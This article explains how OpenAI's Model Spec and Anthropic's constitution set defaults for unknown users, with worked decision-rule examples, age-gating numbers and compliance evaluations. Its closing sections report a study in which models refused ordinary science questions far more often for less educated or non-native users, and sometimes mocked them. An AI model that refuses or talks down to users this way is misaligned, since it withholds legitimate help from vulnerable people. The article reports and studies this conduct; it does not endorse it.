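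## Which rules do deployed assistants follow?

Under OpenAI's published rules, its models assume that a user making an ordinary request wants what a typical person would want. For dangerous requests, they keep to fixed limits whoever is asking. When a user's age is in doubt, ChatGPT treats them as a teenager until they prove they are an adult. Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies more on the model's judgement and is wary of protective rules that apply to everyone. But models don't always behave as their developers intend. In one set of tests, they gave worse answers to people who seemed less educated or less fluent in English.

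### The typical user

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new and old texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

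OpenAI (2025, October 27 version) tells the assistant to assume that users have goals and preferences similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being". This resembles the expected-utility rule, but it replaces the mix of possible senders with one imagined person. In the blood-test example, the typical sender is one of the other adults, so both approaches select Full. If Full could cause a panic attack worth −30 to an anxious person, the expected-utility rule would select Plain instead, but an assistant that pictured only the typical adult would still send Full.

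OpenAI also tells the assistant to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" when the user's intent is unclear, and to state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. A reply that works tolerably well for every likely sender is close to the one minimax regret selects, which here is Plain.

Under the 2025 text, an assistant acting on a user's behalf, for instance by sending emails or buying tickets, should make assumptions that would be acceptable in every plausible scenario. That suggests a minimum standard, which none of the three rules uses. In the blood-test example, a developer could reject any reply whose value falls below a set minimum for at least one type of user, then choose the remaining reply with the highest average. A minimum of 3 would select Plain and a minimum of 4 would select Brief. OpenAI leaves the minimum to the model's judgement.

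OpenAI also prefers actions that the user can reverse. If a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. But OpenAI warns against asking users to confirm trivial steps, because they may start approving everything out of habit. Each unnecessary question would then make the answers to later ones less reliable. A fixed penalty per question doesn't account for this effect. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version of OpenAI's rules lets users override the section on side effects, which they couldn't do before.

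One of OpenAI's 2025 examples gives priority to a child who may be reading the answer with a parent. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the assistant should say that some people believe in it and some don't. Suppose this reply is worth 1 point less than a flat "no" to an adult and 8 points more to a child. Both worst-case rules could favour it however rarely children are present, while the expected-utility rule favours it only if a child is present in at least one conversation in nine. That share is plausible for this question, since few adults need to ask it.

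### Harm to people outside the conversation

The three rules compare how good a response is for different users, but some responses mainly endanger other people. Under the 2025 text, the assistant must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, even to a user who says the question is historical, but it may give a general overview of the drug and its dangers.

An expected-utility chooser could reach the same policy by counting the harm to outsiders. Suppose the recipe is worth 1 point more than the overview to each curious sender, and one sender in 10,000 would use it to make the drug. The overview then has the higher average value if each such use does more than 9,999 points of harm. Under OpenAI's fixed rule, the model doesn't have to estimate the misuse rate or the harm during a conversation, but a genuine historian can't get an exception.

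OpenAI's rules let the assistant answer some requests that a developer guarding against the worst possible sender might refuse. If a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods, the assistant should list them without detailed instructions, although a thief could send the same message. OpenAI says it would be impractical to withhold all knowledge that could have a harmful use. This approach fits a policy that weighs the size of the harm against the benefit to everyone else.

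The assistant can't always rely on what users say about themselves, as the political examples show. In one, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Someone who lies about being anxious in the blood-test example mostly harms themselves, but a lie here could help the liar manipulate someone else. The default therefore has to suit everyone who might make the claim, including people who are lying.

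### Who can change a default?

OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. The 2025 version has five levels:

| Level of the rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | OpenAI, or a developer building a product on the model |
| User | Any of the above, or a user who explicitly asks |
| Guideline | Any of the above, or a user whose messages or history imply it |

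OpenAI says it puts as many rules as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask for swearing. Similarly, a clinician might get a fuller answer just by using technical wording, which would remove most of the burden of correction discussed in the previous section.

Developers can also supply information about the user that the model lacks. In one example, a developer says that the assistant is tutoring a ninth-grade algebra student and should give hints instead of solutions. The student can't override that instruction by demanding the answer. OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose customers, though this check works only if users notice what they are missing.

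Some protections apply to every ChatGPT user. OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and says that personalisation should never override any rule above the guideline level. These protections guarantee everyone a minimum without requiring the whole reply to suit the worst-off group, so they are closer to Rawls's protection of basic rights than to applying maximin to every answer.

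The new version also deals with the difference between satisfaction and utility. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", the fault that led the company to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025. It also criticises a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but should let them decide. For the blood-test message, this favours letting the user choose between a short summary and a technical explanation over sending whichever seems better for them without asking.

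Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several principles already support the answers in many of the new examples, so these examples don't teach the model what to do in hard cases, such as when a default helps one group and harms another. Telling the model to respect human intent doesn't settle whose intent should count most when the user is unknown.

### Anthropic's case against blanket protection

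Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude in a document it calls a constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 22, 2026), the company uses the document in training and it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though Claude's replies may not always follow it. Unlike the old version, which was mostly a list of principles, the new one explains why Anthropic wants this behaviour. It keeps rigid rules only for a small set of absolute prohibitions.

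The Decoder reports that Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that could backfire. A developer might adopt such a rule to protect users in crisis. As with Brief and the blood-test message, everyone would get a referral because a few people badly need one. Even someone who only wanted to talk through a quarrel with a friend would get one.

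Anthropic worries that training a model to recommend a professional every time might teach it to put following procedure ahead of helping people, including in other conversations. The utility table can't represent this effect because it scores the reply to one message at a time. If Anthropic is right, a default that looks best for vulnerable people in one kind of conversation could make the model less useful to them in others. Measuring the effect would require training otherwise identical models with and without the rule.

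Relying on judgement has a drawback too, because it makes the assistant harder to predict, and predictability was one of OpenAI's reasons for writing defaults down. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also explains why it wants models to follow the levels of authority rather than their own view of what would benefit society. Under this approach, the developer weighs one group's gain against another's loss when writing the rules, instead of leaving the model to do so for each user.

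### When the user might be under 18

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. Under these principles, teenagers' safety comes first even when it conflicts with other goals. OpenAI consulted outside experts, including the American Psychological Association.

The principles apply to known teenagers, but Dicki (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec with U18 Teen Safety Principles for ChatGPT*, reports that accounts of uncertain age also get the under-18 experience until the user verifies that they are an adult. The 2025 Model Spec lets OpenAI vary system-level rules by age, and users can't override those rules, so an adult can't remove the restrictions just by typing "I'm 30".

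This default protects a vulnerable group, and everyone else can correct it. An example with invented numbers shows how much the correction matters. Suppose an adult loses 3 points under the teenage settings and a teenager loses 8 under the adult ones. If nobody could verify their age, the teenage settings would have the higher average score only if teenagers made up more than 3/11, or 27%, of the doubtful accounts. If every adult could verify at a loss of 1 point, the threshold would fall to 1/9, or 11%. If half the adults could not or would not verify, the threshold would be 20%.

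Suppose there are a million accounts and 5% belong to teenagers. A prediction system marks 90% of the teenagers and 5% of the adults as possibly under 18. It therefore gives the teenage settings to 45,000 teenagers and 47,500 adults, so most of the people who get them are adults. The default is still worthwhile on average, because teenagers make up 49% of the marked accounts, well above any of the thresholds. Applying the same settings to all million accounts would not be worthwhile, because the share of teenagers would be only 5%, which is below every threshold.

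The result also depends on how much doubt triggers the restrictions. If OpenAI made the system more cautious, marking 99% of teenagers and 30% of adults, it would protect another 4,500 teenagers and restrict another 237,500 adults. Fewer than 2% of the newly marked accounts would belong to teenagers, so an expected-utility chooser would reject the change. With these utilities, OpenAI would make the change under both worst-case rules, and would go on to restrict every account that could possibly belong to a teenager. A policy of protecting users "when in doubt" can therefore follow either approach, depending on where the company sets the cut-off.

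Complaints would be a poor guide for setting that cut-off. Adults have a reason to object when the system mistakes them for teenagers, but teenagers mistaken for adults may be glad of the extra freedom. A company that adjusted the system until complaints stopped would probably protect too few teenagers. It could instead test the system on people whose ages it already knew and report both kinds of error.

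### Do models follow the rules?

When OpenAI published the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. In tests earlier that year, the company had measured compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own published rules. It generated prompts to test each statement and used the developers' own models to judge the replies. A developer's model should at least satisfy that developer's rules when the judge is also the developer's own model, but *SpecEval* found systematic inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20%. An automated judge can share the tested model's blind spots, so agreement between them wouldn't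 prove that a reply was good for the user.

Overall scores also don't show which users the failures affect. A model that broke a rule in 13% of conversations could have done so equally often for everyone, or mostly for people who write in a second language. To find out, researchers have to give the model the same questions from different users.

### Who gets worse answers?

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 designed to catch common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying education, English proficiency and country of origin. For comparison, they also asked the questions with no biography, as happens when the user is unknown.

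On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than when they were given no user biography. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear only for Claude. There was weaker evidence of a drop in Llama 3's accuracy for less educated users who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's declines were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most overall for users with both characteristics, so a developer who checked education and language separately could miss the largest drop.

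The user's country had a much larger effect when the biographies described people with little education than when they described highly educated people. Among the highly educated, Claude did significantly worse for users from Iran on both sets of questions, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between the United States, Iran and China. Claude was also less accurate for women than for men on the misconception questions.

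The models differed most in how often they refused to answer:

| Model | No biography | Less educated, non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

For Claude, that is about 70 more refusals per 1,000 questions. It answered some questions on topics including nuclear power, anatomy and women's health for other users, but not for less educated users from Iran or Russia. In one case it told a user that the terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

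These failures differ from the conflict in the blood-test example because a science question has the same right answer for everyone, and all three rules would require the model to give it. Knowing more about the user shouldn't lower accuracy, because a model can always ignore an irrelevant biography. The default reply for an unknown person would have served these users better than the replies the models adapted to them.

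Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that biased training data and human feedback may both be responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their mistakes. Training may also teach a model to avoid answering people it might mislead. They didn't test either explanation. If the second is right, the model was protecting people from being misled, but it left them with less information than everyone else. The under-18 settings also restrict people based on a guess, but OpenAI has published the principles behind them. Adults can also get those restrictions lifted, while the user from the small village had no way to lift the ones they faced.

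The researchers acknowledge that the experiment was artificial. People rarely introduce themselves with a biography before a multiple-choice question, and the model-written biographies may have exaggerated stereotypes. All the questions were in English, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show how today's assistants perform. The name experiments by Zhong and colleagues covered newer models, but the users in them differed mainly in fame and occupation, not in fluency or schooling.

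Poole-Dayan and colleagues were concerned that ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about users between conversations, could produce the same effect without any biography. Under new guidance in the 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. It should also use that knowledge silently or naturally where possible. This avoids awkward reminders of old conversations, but makes a wrong inference even harder for the user to notice and correct. A developer could test memory's effect by sending the same questions with it switched on and off, and comparing accuracy and refusals for each group of users.
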